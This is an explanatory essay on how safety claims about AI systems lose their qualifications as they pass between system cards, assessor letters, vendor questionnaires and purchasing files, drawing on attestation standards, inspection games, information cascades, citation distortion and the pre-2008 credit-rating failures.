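# Portable safety evidence for AI systems and the laundering of unverified claims

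## What is portable safety evidence, and what does it mean to launder a claim?

Portable safety evidence is evidence about a system's safety that one party produces and others rely on without repeating the work. For an AI system, it can be a test result, an auditor's opinion, a certificate or a digitally signed record. Many people have to rely on the same examination because most of them could not do their own. A hospital that buys an AI assistant has no laboratory for testing language models, and its insurer probably knows even less about them. A developer also could not let every customer examine its systems.

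The arrangement saves a lot of work, and ordinary life depends on it (taxi passengers do not test the brakes). But it also allows laundering, in which a statement can gain authority as it passes from document to document even though nobody has checked it again.

Several kinds of evidence about AI now circulate in this way. When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators write reports on tests they ran themselves. Certification bodies issue management-system certificates, which cover how a company organises its AI work and are based on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Component lists, in formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX, name the parts of a piece of software and sometimes the AI model inside it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that these lists omit which model or tool made a given change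 and whether a person reviewed it. Signed model files carry a cryptographic signature that lets a recipient detect any change made since the publisher signed the file.

### One test on its way to a hospital

A hypothetical developer is about to release version 4.1 of a language model and wants to know whether it recommends dangerous doses of medicines. Its safety team writes 500 questions and tests the model on them without tools, so the model can't search the web or access patient records. Doctors grade the answers and accept 480. Of the 20 they reject, 14 concern children.

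The *claim* is the statement in question, in this case that the model does not recommend dangerous doses. The *evidence* is the material that bears on the claim, here the questions, answers and grades. The evidence's *scope* is the exact version, configuration, tests, period and purpose it covers. An *attestation* is a named party's recorded statement that a claim is true, and that party is its *issuer*. An *assessor* is an outside party that examines a system and reports on it. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on an attestation without checking the claim, as the hospital is about to do.

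| Document | Wording | What dropped out | Authority added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | "Safe answers to 96% of medication questions in internal testing" | The failed tests, and the fact that most of them concerned children | An official publication under the developer's name |
| Assessor's letter, after a reading of the card and two interviews | "We reviewed the developer's medication-safety testing and found the process sound" | The 96%, and who chose the questions | An outside firm's name and signature |
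| Questionnaire from a vendor whose ward assistant runs on version 4.3 and reads patient records | "Independently tested for safety? Yes, letter on file" | The version, the absence of tools, and the fact that the assessor ran no tests | A formal answer in a purchasing process |
| Hospital's purchasing file | "Independently tested" | The letter, and with it any way back to the test | The hospital's own approval, which its clinicians will trust |

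The system card and the letter are both accurate. The error enters with the questionnaire, where a salesperson had to answer yes or no and had a letter from an outside firm. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines terms for testing and certification, helps explain the error. It classifies such work by who performs it. First-party work comes from the provider of the thing being examined, second-party work from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and third-party work from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still does first-party work.

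By that standard, the dose test was entirely first-party. The assessor may well have been a true third party, but it examined documents and never put a question to the model. The phrase "independently tested" combines the assessor's independence with the developer's testing. The hospital bought version 4.3 with access to patient records, and nobody ran a dose test on that product. If the hospital installs it on a children's ward, it will be relying on the claim in the setting where the original test results were worst.

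### Passports and background checks

Computer security has names for two ways a verdict can reach the party that relies on it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023) describes how one machine can decide whether to trust another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard. A device, called the attester, produces evidence about its own state, such as measurements of the software it has loaded. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. The relying party, perhaps a bank's server, then applies its own policy to that result and decides whether to deal with the device.

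In the passport pattern, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, keeps the result, and presents it to one relying party after another, as a traveller shows a passport at each border. In the background check pattern, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly, much as an employer contacts an applicant's old university instead of accepting a photocopied diploma. The two patterns can also be combined, because a relying party that has run a background check may return the result to the device, which can then present it to others as a passport.

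System cards, certificates and assessors' letters mostly work like passports, since the developer or vendor holds them and shows them to customers. This keeps them cheap, but it means customers rely on a past judgement presented by the party with the most to gain from it.

In the passport pattern, the device passes the verifier's result along without interpreting it, so the relying party can work from the verifier's own verdict. The hospital did not get even that, because the vendor passed along only a description of the letter. A background check would have taken one telephone call to ask the assessor whether it had tested the ward assistant, and the assessor would have had to answer no. Birkholz and colleagues also require evidence to be securely tied to the machine it describes, so that nobody can present a sounder machine's measurements as a worse machine's, but nothing tied the dose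 test to version 4.3.

They distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which "is a choice one makes about another system". The paperwork in the example increased the hospital's trust in the assistant but did not change the assistant's trustworthiness.

### Who said it, and is it true?

Someone who receives a statement about an AI system needs to know who said it, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it is true, and whether it applies to the case at hand. People easily treat these four questions as one because a green tick on a screen seems to answer them all.

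An issuer computes a digital signature from a record's exact contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key's holder signed the record and that it hasn't changed since. To learn whose key it is, the reader needs a directory or registry they already trust. A record has *integrity* if it is unaltered and comes from its named issuer, but what it says may still be false.

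The people who design such records acknowledge this. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for digital credentials, warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims" in a credential. W3C, the web's standards body, made the specification an official recommendation in May 2025. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, recognizes that a producer with a valid key could sign a false report. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) and *AEX* (2026) describe designs for signed AI outputs that let a reader confirm where an output came from, but not that its content is safe or true. Even if the developer had signed its system card and the assessor had signed its letter, the hospital could have obtained two authentic documents and held the same wrong belief.

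Checking whether a claim is true requires examining the claim itself, such as by repeating the test or reviewing its records. Checking whether the claim is applicable requires different work. ISO/IEC call the first verification, which confirms that a statement about past events or results is truthful, and the second validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use.

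A claim can be reliable even when relying on it is unjustified, without anyone having made a mistake. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give the example of an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, and then she edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. Alglave and Cousot therefore treat the reliability of a claim and the justification for relying on it as separate conditions, each with its own tests.

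Hospitals already face this problem. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, an American hospital records software company. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance. The paper attributes the gap to differences between the patients in an evaluation and the patients a hospital treats. The remedy is to test locally, but of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias, while the rest relied on someone else's evidence or had none.

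Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, define an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". Their examples include claims about who created a piece of content, where a software release came from, and a model's version and "capability bounds", meaning what it can and cannot do.

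The definition works for authorship because the recipient can check the signature personally. It is harder to apply to a model's version. Hardware can measure the software on a machine and sign the measurement, but the recipient must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's operator. The definition seems too strong for capability bounds. The hospital can't reproduce 500 graded answers by calculation, so anyone who accepts a signed statement about them is still trusting the issuer, although the signature does confirm who the issuer is.

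An issuer can narrow this gap by publishing enough for outsiders to prove its claims wrong if they are false. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a Google draft still in progress, proposes a format in which a provider lists its privacy and security claims and links to the evidence for them. The provider also grades that evidence from level 1 (the program file is public) to level 5 (a formal mathematical proof of the security properties exists). The draft notes that such documents communicate claims and do not enforce them, so an evaluator still has to follow the links and check the evidence.

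The older definition in the ISO/IEC vocabulary requires less independence from the issuer but more prior work. As reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, it defines attesting as deciding, and then stating, that someone has shown the thing under examination to meet its stated requirements. A note adds that this gives no legal guarantee by itself. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, certificates likewise depend on a prior independent evaluation. The letter in the hospital's case was not based on any stated requirement about doses or any demonstration by the assessor. It attested to a process, and readers had to infer anything beyond that themselves.

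### When a claim's standing rises without a check

A claim is laundered when it gains authority from one document to the next without any added verification. To check for this, a reviewer can compare two neighbouring documents, identify what a reasonable reader of the later one would believe that a reader of the earlier one would not, and look for the work that justifies the difference. That work has to bear on the claim itself. Two interviews with a safety team, for example, can support "the process is sound" but not "tested". A claim also gains authority when it is widened, as when a test of "version 4.1 without tools" is later cited as a test of "the AI".

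One real case involves Evolv, an American company that sells AI weapons scanners to stadiums and schools. In 2022 NCS4, a university centre, published a report that gave Evolv's scanner 2.84 points out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* disclosed a private version, in which the scanner scored 1.3 for large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, from IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, reported that Evolv had paid for the evaluation, drafted the scoring criteria and struck out unfavourable passages in tracked changes. Evolv then advertised the result as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

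NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback and had made no direct edits. It also said that its reports lack controls and so are not "a validation of capabilities". Evolv argued that publishing the details would help attackers. That may be a fair reason to withhold the knife results, but it does not explain why Evolv used the word "validation". Nobody had run another test between NCS4's report of what its evaluators observed and Evolv's advertisement. Silicon UK reported a similar dispute in Britain in *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, where the testing firm Metrix NDT said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system".

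Laundering overlaps with fraud but differs from it. The laundering in the hospital's case didn't require anyone to lie, whereas fraud requires someone who knows that a statement is false or misleading. Fraud also doesn't require a chain of documents. For example, in 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons. That allegation concerns what Evolv told its customers, so its merits don't depend on whether NCS4 wrote a report.

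Honest error also differs from laundering. If the doctors had misgraded 50 answers, the system card would have been wrong, but it would still have described the result as coming from one internal test, giving the claim no more standing than that check supported. Laundering makes such an error more dangerous by hiding how little the claim has been checked.

Marketing that overstates safety usually goes directly from seller to buyer. Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its software, which writes summaries of patients' records, had a severe hallucination rate (the rate of serious fabrications) below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office alleged that this figure was "likely inaccurate", and the company denied any wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Whether or not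 the figure was accurate, a hospital that read it knew that it came from the seller. If an assessor or a trade journal had repeated it as its own finding, the figure would have seemed to have a second source, even though nobody had measured the rate again.

Laundering is hardest to distinguish from legitimate summary, because every summary leaves things out. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that compression is acceptable when a reader can still reconstruct the main steps from task to result and from result to judgement. One of Samadi's cases is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium" overall. Voice was rated low risk, and text only marginally crossed into medium. The label is less precise than the findings, but the card gives them directly below it, and the label matches the more worrying of the two results. It doesn't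 make the claim seem better established than the findings do, so it counts as a legitimate summary. Samadi does warn that people may repeat the category more readily than its qualification.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measures how easily qualifications get lost when AI systems summarise. It uses 100 invented claims, each repeated on several web pages that all depend on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Asked directly, GPT-4o, now an old model, judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step had to answer from GPT-4o's written summary alone, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3.

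## How does one unverified claim come to be trusted by many parties?

Relying on somebody else's check is usually sensible. Suppose 50 hospitals want to install the same AI system, and a proper review would cost each of them $100,000. Together they would spend $5 million, much of it on asking the same model the same questions. Even a hospital with the staff to do a review would normally reach the model through the developer's interface, so it couldn't turn off the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. An outside assessor with full access and a specialist team may well learn more from one review than the hospitals would from 50.

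### Fifty deployers and one audit

Some invented figures show how large the advantage can be. The hospitals are called deployers here, since the same arithmetic applies to any organisation that uses an AI system. There is a 5% chance that the system has a serious flaw. A deployer's own review catches a flaw 60% of the time, and a real audit by a shared assessor catches it 90% of the time. A deployer is exposed if it unknowingly installs a flawed system.

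If every deployer does its own review and keeps the result to itself, the expected number of exposed deployers is 50 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1.0. If they all rely on the audit instead, the number is 50 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.25. If the assessor signed the attestation without doing the audit, the deployers hold the same document as they would after a real audit, but the number is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5, which is ten times as high.

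On these figures, deployers are still better off relying on the attestation than on their own reviews as long as they are more than two-thirds sure the audit took place, which is a fairly low threshold. But the averages hide a difference in how the harm is distributed.

| Arrangement | Expected number exposed | If the system is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Own reviews, findings kept private | 1.0 | About 30 deployers find the flaw and 20 install the system |
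| Shared attestation, audit done | 0.25 | 90% chance that nobody installs it, 10% chance that all 50 do |
| Shared attestation, audit never done | 2.5 | All 50 install it |
| Own reviews, findings shared | Almost 0 | Somebody almost certainly finds the flaw and warns the others |

If 50 deployers rely on the same attestation and it is wrong, they all fail together, much as highly rated mortgage securities did in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A hospital among them has no neighbouring hospital that rejected the system and can explain why.

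Reviewers who share their findings do far better than the audit if their reviews are independent. Three independent reviews all miss a flaw only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% for the audit, and the chance that 50 all miss it is effectively zero. But if all 50 reviewers use the same public set of test questions, and a tenth of serious flaws lie outside it, the pooled reviews will still miss that tenth, and the deployers will have spent $5 million to match one audit.

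### When does a deployer check for itself?

A deployer that counts only its own costs will check a claim when

c < q × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, q is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check detects this, and L is the loss the deployer would avoid. Let L be $10 million and keep d at 0.6 and c at $100,000. Before any audit q is 5%, so a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $300,000, and the deployer pays for it. It would stop only if q fell below about 1.7%.

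A trusted audit lowers q well below that. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 have the flaw. The audit approves 5 of them along with the 950 sound ones (assuming it never rejects a sound system), so the chance that an approved system is flawed is 5 in 955, or about 0.5%. A check is now worth only about $31,000. The other 49 deployers have read the same attestation and can make the same calculation, so everyone stops checking at once. On these figures, it makes sense for a deployer to stop even if it thinks there is just under a 25% chance that the audit never happened.

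Each deployer leaves the benefit to the others out of its calculation. If one hospital checked and shared the result, the check would be worth about $1.6 million to the group, but no single hospital gains enough to pay $100,000 for it. A hospital may also set L too low because its patients bear much of the harm.

The condition is too simple to describe real organisations. It assumes that every deployer faces the same costs and losses, but the American hospital figures given earlier show that some buyers check and others don't. Some check because a regulator or an insurer requires it. The condition also assumes that the deployer knows q, but deployers often estimate q mainly from the attestation itself.

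### What the assessor does when nobody checks

Once the deployers trust the assessor enough to stop checking its work, the assessor has one less reason to be honest. Suppose it can save $400,000 by signing without doing the tests, but would lose $2 million in damages and business if anyone found out. Skipping the tests is then profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%, and with no deployer checking, that chance is close to zero.

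Game theorists call this an inspection game. The study of these games began with arms-control problems in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest case, there is one deployer, one assessor, and a check that always reveals a skipped audit. If the assessor always does the audit, the deployer has no reason to check. But if the deployer never checks, the assessor has no reason to do the audit, and if the assessor never does it, the deployer has a reason to check again. The only stable outcome is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the assessor sometimes skips the audit and the deployer sometimes checks, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

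The deployer's rate is 20%, for the reason just given. The assessor skips just enough audits to raise q to 1.7%, the point at which a check becomes worth doing. That is about 25% of audits, as before.

If the penalty doubles to $4 million, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to make the assessor indifferent between doing an audit and skipping it. The deployer therefore checks half as often, and the assessor still skips about one audit in four. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, made the same prediction for criminals and police, that higher punishment reduces control and leaves crime unchanged. In a laboratory test, inspectors did inspect less when punishment rose. Halving the cost of a check from $100,000 to $50,000 does reduce skipping, from about 25% of audits to about 7%.

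The game leaves out several factors. A regulator that commits to inspecting a fixed share of audits avoids the paradox, because its inspections don't fall when the penalty rises. An assessor that expects to sell hundreds of attestations has a reputation to protect, and some people work honestly whether or not anyone is looking. Much also depends on who picks and pays the assessor.

The game, however, overstates how likely hospitals are to catch an assessor who skips the audit. A hospital's review examines the AI system, which has no flaw to find 95% of the time, so the assessor would usually escape notice even if all 50 hospitals checked. If these reviews were the only deterrent, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times what the assessor saves by skipping the audit, or $8 million. Requesting the test records would expose the missing audit whether or not the system had a flaw.

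### One report in three documents

A careful deployer may want several attestations, which is a good idea if they rest on separate work. But if they all rely on one test, the deployer can end up counting that test several times.

A deployer that counts the same test report several times will become too confident that a system is safe. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe (odds of 1 to 9), then reads a favourable report of a kind that is five times as likely to appear for a safe system as for an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 1 to 45, or a 2.2% chance that the system is unsafe. But if the deployer meets the same report in a system card, an assessor's letter and a trade magazine, and mistakes these for three separate findings, it will multiply by five three times and reach odds of 1 to 1,125, or a 0.09% chance.

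The right figure is still 2.2%, because nobody has done further testing. With the costs used above, a check is worth about $130,000 at 2.2% doubt, so the deployer should pay for one. At 0.09%, the check seems to be worth about $5,000.

People do make this mistake. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, attribute it largely to complexity. In their experiment, participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced a rough estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, along with three reports that each averaged A's estimate with one of the others. In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Undoing the averaging gives a mean of 7.75, while a plain average of the four numbers they saw is about 9.9, because A's high estimate is included in all of them.

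Enke and Zimmermann measured how well participants corrected for reports that shared a source, on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (treating every report as independent). The median participant scored 0.68, and higher stakes lowered this only to 0.65. In a version with simpler arithmetic the median was 0, so people can allow for a shared source when the calculation is easy.

Ordinary readers also become more confident in a claim when several articles repeat it from a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports an experiment in which 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one unfavourable article, while a comparison group read one article on each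 side. Four experts raised confidence by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. Readers could pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they had noticed the repetition.

Those readers' judgement is defensible, because an expert whom four journalists choose may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the study with essays by students, who had no means of judging their sources, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement was only one point.

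Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues later qualified this finding in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*. They showed people up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, hearing from the same expert repeatedly had much the same effect as hearing from independent experts. After that, confidence levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise for those who saw new ones. Readers do eventually discount repetition, then, but a purchasing file with three or four documents may be too short for that to happen.

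### Following the buyers ahead

Double counting is an error of reasoning, but a false claim can also spread among people who reason perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an informational cascade, a situation in which a person who has seen what others did does best to copy them, whatever that person's own information suggests.

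Suppose several hospitals decide in turn whether to buy an AI system that is in fact unsafe. Each starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then does a private review that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Each can see whether earlier hospitals bought the system, but not what their reviews found. If a hospital's evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

Avon goes first. Its review is wrong and favourable, so it buys. Birch can infer that Avon's review was favourable, and its own review is wrong in the same way, so it buys too. Cedar's review correctly rates the system unsafe, which is evidence against safety of 3 to 1. But Cedar has also seen two purchases in a row, which would happen 66% of the time with a safe system and 16% of the time with an unsafe one, a ratio of 4.2 to 1 in favour of safety. Combining the two, Cedar estimates a 58% chance that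 the system is safe and buys it.

Dunmore comes next and sees three purchases. Cedar would have bought regardless of its own review, so Dunmore learns nothing from Cedar's purchase. Dunmore will therefore also buy regardless of its own review, as will every hospital after it. The fiftieth hospital sees 49 purchases, but they reflect only two reviews, both of which were wrong.

With reviews of this quality, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a 19% chance that the line of hospitals settles on the wrong choice. A single hospital relying only on its own review would be wrong 25% of the time, so imitation lowers the error rate by only six percentage points. If the 50 hospitals had pooled their reviews and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

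In a starker example from *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), a hundred diners choose between restaurants A and B, with a slight prior expectation that A is better. Ninety-nine have private information in favour of B, but the one who favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels out the first diner's choice, so the slight prior decides the matter, and everybody eats at A. If the second diner had followed their own information, the rest would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm to later diners a herd externality, and shows that a large enough group can gain by preventing its first few members from seeing what anyone else chose.

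Cascades break more easily than their size suggests, because they depend on a few early decisions however many people have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public finding weaker than one person's private information can be enough to overturn a cascade. In their calculations, about ten public findings per thousand decisions raise the chance of ending up right from 81% to 98%. A published test of an AI system therefore has considerable value even after hundreds of organisations have bought the system, provided that the test is new work.

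Several assumptions of these models don't hold for buyers of AI systems. In the models, private information is free, but a review costs money. Banerjee points out that costs would tempt people to rely on others' efforts and so make herding worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues agree in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), that costs encourage cascades. The other differences mostly make herding less likely. Hospitals tell each other their reasons as well as what they bought. They can try a system on one ward before buying it for all of them, and onlookers learn more from a cautious trial than from a yes or no. Failures also come to light after installation, whereas in the basic models nobody can learn from results.

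Something similar seems to happen in practice. The 2021 survey cites research on transplant patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead in the queue had refused them.

### How citations made a hypothesis into a fact

In a cascade, people copy decisions, but scientific papers give reasons and references, so a reader could in principle trace any claim back to its data. The neurologist Steven Greenberg tested how well this works for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

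*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the 675 citations between the 242 papers that discussed the molecules in question. Only a few papers contained original data that bore on the claim. Four that supported it had become leading authorities, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

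Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The supportive papers received 94% of the citations to original data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, so other scientists were passing over unwelcome results or had never heard of them, rather than avoiding particular authors.

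Review articles also did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted chains of citation, in which one paper cites another that cites a third, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of them, and none of the four contained new data on the question. The chain count somewhat exaggerates the scale, since there were only 636 supportive citations and one citation can belong to thousands of chains. Still, a reader who followed the references would nearly always have passed through those reviews.

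Some claims changed as later papers cited them. An early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later papers cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage, although nobody had done an experiment in the meantime to settle the question. Nine of the 37 citations given for that statement led to papers that did not address the timing. In another case, a study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited the study as support, and one said that it had confirmed the claim.

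The distortions also appeared in successful grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information law and found biased or invented support in eight. Some applicants had used it to justify their proposed research.

This closely resembles laundering, and it happened in a literature where trained readers could look up the public sources. Greenberg did not test whether the claim about β amyloid is true, and a badly supported claim may still be right. Sorting citations into supportive and critical also takes judgement, although a second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

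Evidence from one muscle disease can't establish how common the problem is. The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in 51 studies on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs, where a paper that questioned the operation's effectiveness received two citations. The bias was milder in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, papers that found harm to human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found none.

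## Why did credit ratings fail the investors who relied on them?

Before 2008, investors relied on credit ratings much as the 50 hospitals relied on their shared audit, but with far more money at stake. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. The highest grade is AAA. Grades down to BBB count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) counted 2.1 million ratings outstanding from agencies registered in the United States at the end of 2023, and these three accounted for 94% of them.

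A rating is an attestation in a very portable form. The claim, that a security carries no more than a certain risk of default, fits into three letters, and thousands of relying parties can act on it without opening a loan file. The agency is the assessor and also issues the attestation. It usually works for the company that wants to sell the security. (Finance calls that seller the security's issuer, so the trade's name for the arrangement is "issuer-pays".)

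For most of their history the agencies graded companies and governments, but from the 1990s they also graded large numbers of structured securities, which banks build from pools of mortgages and other loans. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites Fitch figures showing that about 60% of the world's structured products were rated AAA, the top grade, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave that rating to about 30 of these securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the securities it had rated AAA that year.

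### A grade that worked as a licence

Regulators had written credit ratings into law. In the 1930s US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. White (2009), an economist, told a Senate committee that such rules gave the agencies' judgements "the force of law". In 1975 the SEC created the category "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" for agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. White argued that the category became a barrier to entry, and at the end of 2000 it had only three members.

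Capital rules made high ratings valuable to banks. Banks must fund part of what they own with capital from their shareholders, which is expensive, and from 2001 the amount required for a structured security depended on its rating. A US bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA securities, $8 for BBB securities, and $4 for ordinary home loans it held directly. A bank could therefore cut the capital it needed by more than half by selling its mortgages and buying AAA securities made from similar ones.

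Under *regulatory reliance*, a legal rule gives an attestation an official effect, so that parties want it whether or not it is informative. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, the legal scholar Frank Partnoy (1999) argued that rating agencies mostly sell regulatory licences. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds needs the grade even if its managers think the agency incompetent, so the bonds' seller will pay for it. On this theory an agency can be wrong for years without losing business, contrary to the usual view that agencies depend on their reputations and lose customers when their grades prove wrong.

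Insurers' behaviour fits the theory fairly well. *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2015) found that US insurance companies, whose capital requirements depend on ratings, tended to choose the higher-yielding and riskier bonds within a given grade. The insurers evidently knew that bonds with the same grade differed in risk, and they bought the ones that paid the most for the capital they had to hold.

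But regulation can't be the whole explanation. Investors were paying for Moody's manuals from 1909, two decades before regulators used them. Many private contracts also still require ratings even though no law compels them to, which is one reason the reforms described below had less effect than their supporters hoped.

### How small errors became large ones

Structured finance turns risky loans into apparently safe securities by setting the order in which investors take losses. For example, a bank might pool two loans, each due to repay $1 and each with a 10% chance of default, and sell two claims on the pool, known as tranches. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both default.

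If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim on the pool fails only when both default, the claim's risk depends on how correlated the defaults are. If they are independent, the claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1%. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single loan. In general, the chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 2.8%, almost three times what an agency that assumed independence would have estimated, even if it had judged each loan correctly.

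The agencies had little practice at estimating this number. An analyst can grade a company's bond without considering whether other companies will fail at the same time, but the grade of a senior claim depends on whether defaults happen together.

Banks then repeated the procedure. The junior claim on the two independent loans fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools it with an identical junior claim from a second pair of loans, it can sell a new senior claim that fails only when both juniors fail, which is 3.6% of the time. That looks much safer than any of the four loans. But if each loan defaults 15% of the time instead of the 10% the bank assumed, the new claim fails 7.7% of the time, more than twice the rate the bank calculated.

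Coval and colleagues simulated this on a realistic scale. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, in which case investors would recover half its value. The correlation between defaults was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. Each pool had a junior slice that absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, a middle slice that absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior slice that absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle slices into a new pool and sliced it the same way. Securities of this kind are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The table gives the grades the slices would deserve under different assumptions, omitting plus and minus signs.

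| Assumption | Middle slice, first pool | Senior slice, first pool | Middle slice, re-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (5% default, 0.20 correlation) | BBB | AAA | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB |
| Default chance 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale |
| Correlation 0.40 | BB | A | B |
| Correlation 0.60 | B | BBB | C |

An error of two and a half percentage points in the estimated chance of default barely changes the grade of the underlying bonds, but it lowers the re-pooled slice from AAA to BBB. At a 10% default chance, that slice loses half its expected payoff. The grade of a first pool's senior slice falls to A, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%.

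Real mortgage securities followed a similar pattern. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA securities made directly from home loans had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, despite the downgrades. Losses were much larger on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled mortgage securities into new ones. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated eventual write-downs of $420 billion on $641 billion of these CDOs. They also found that banks had placed some 5,500 BBB subprime bonds (bonds backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) into the CDOs about 37,000 times, often through side contracts that tracked a bond without owning it. As a result, many investors who thought they held different securities were exposed to the same loans.

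By 2006, other structured securities made up 55% of CDO collateral, up from 2.6% in 1998. Large-scale subprime lending was also new, so the agencies had little history for estimating default rates. The loans in a pool often came from the same regions and years.

Even an accurate AAA rating would have misled some buyers. A rating covers how likely a loss is and sometimes how large, but not the economic conditions in which it would occur. Coval and colleagues compare a bond that defaults only if a hurricane strikes with a security that defaults only if the stock market collapses. The two can have the same chance of default and so the same rating, but the second should pay a much higher return because it defaults when its owner's other investments are also failing. Senior structured securities resembled the second. By rating them on the scale used for corporate bonds, the agencies created what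 Coval and colleagues call an "illusion of comparability". Investors who treated the two as equivalent because their ratings matched were reading the attestation beyond its scope.

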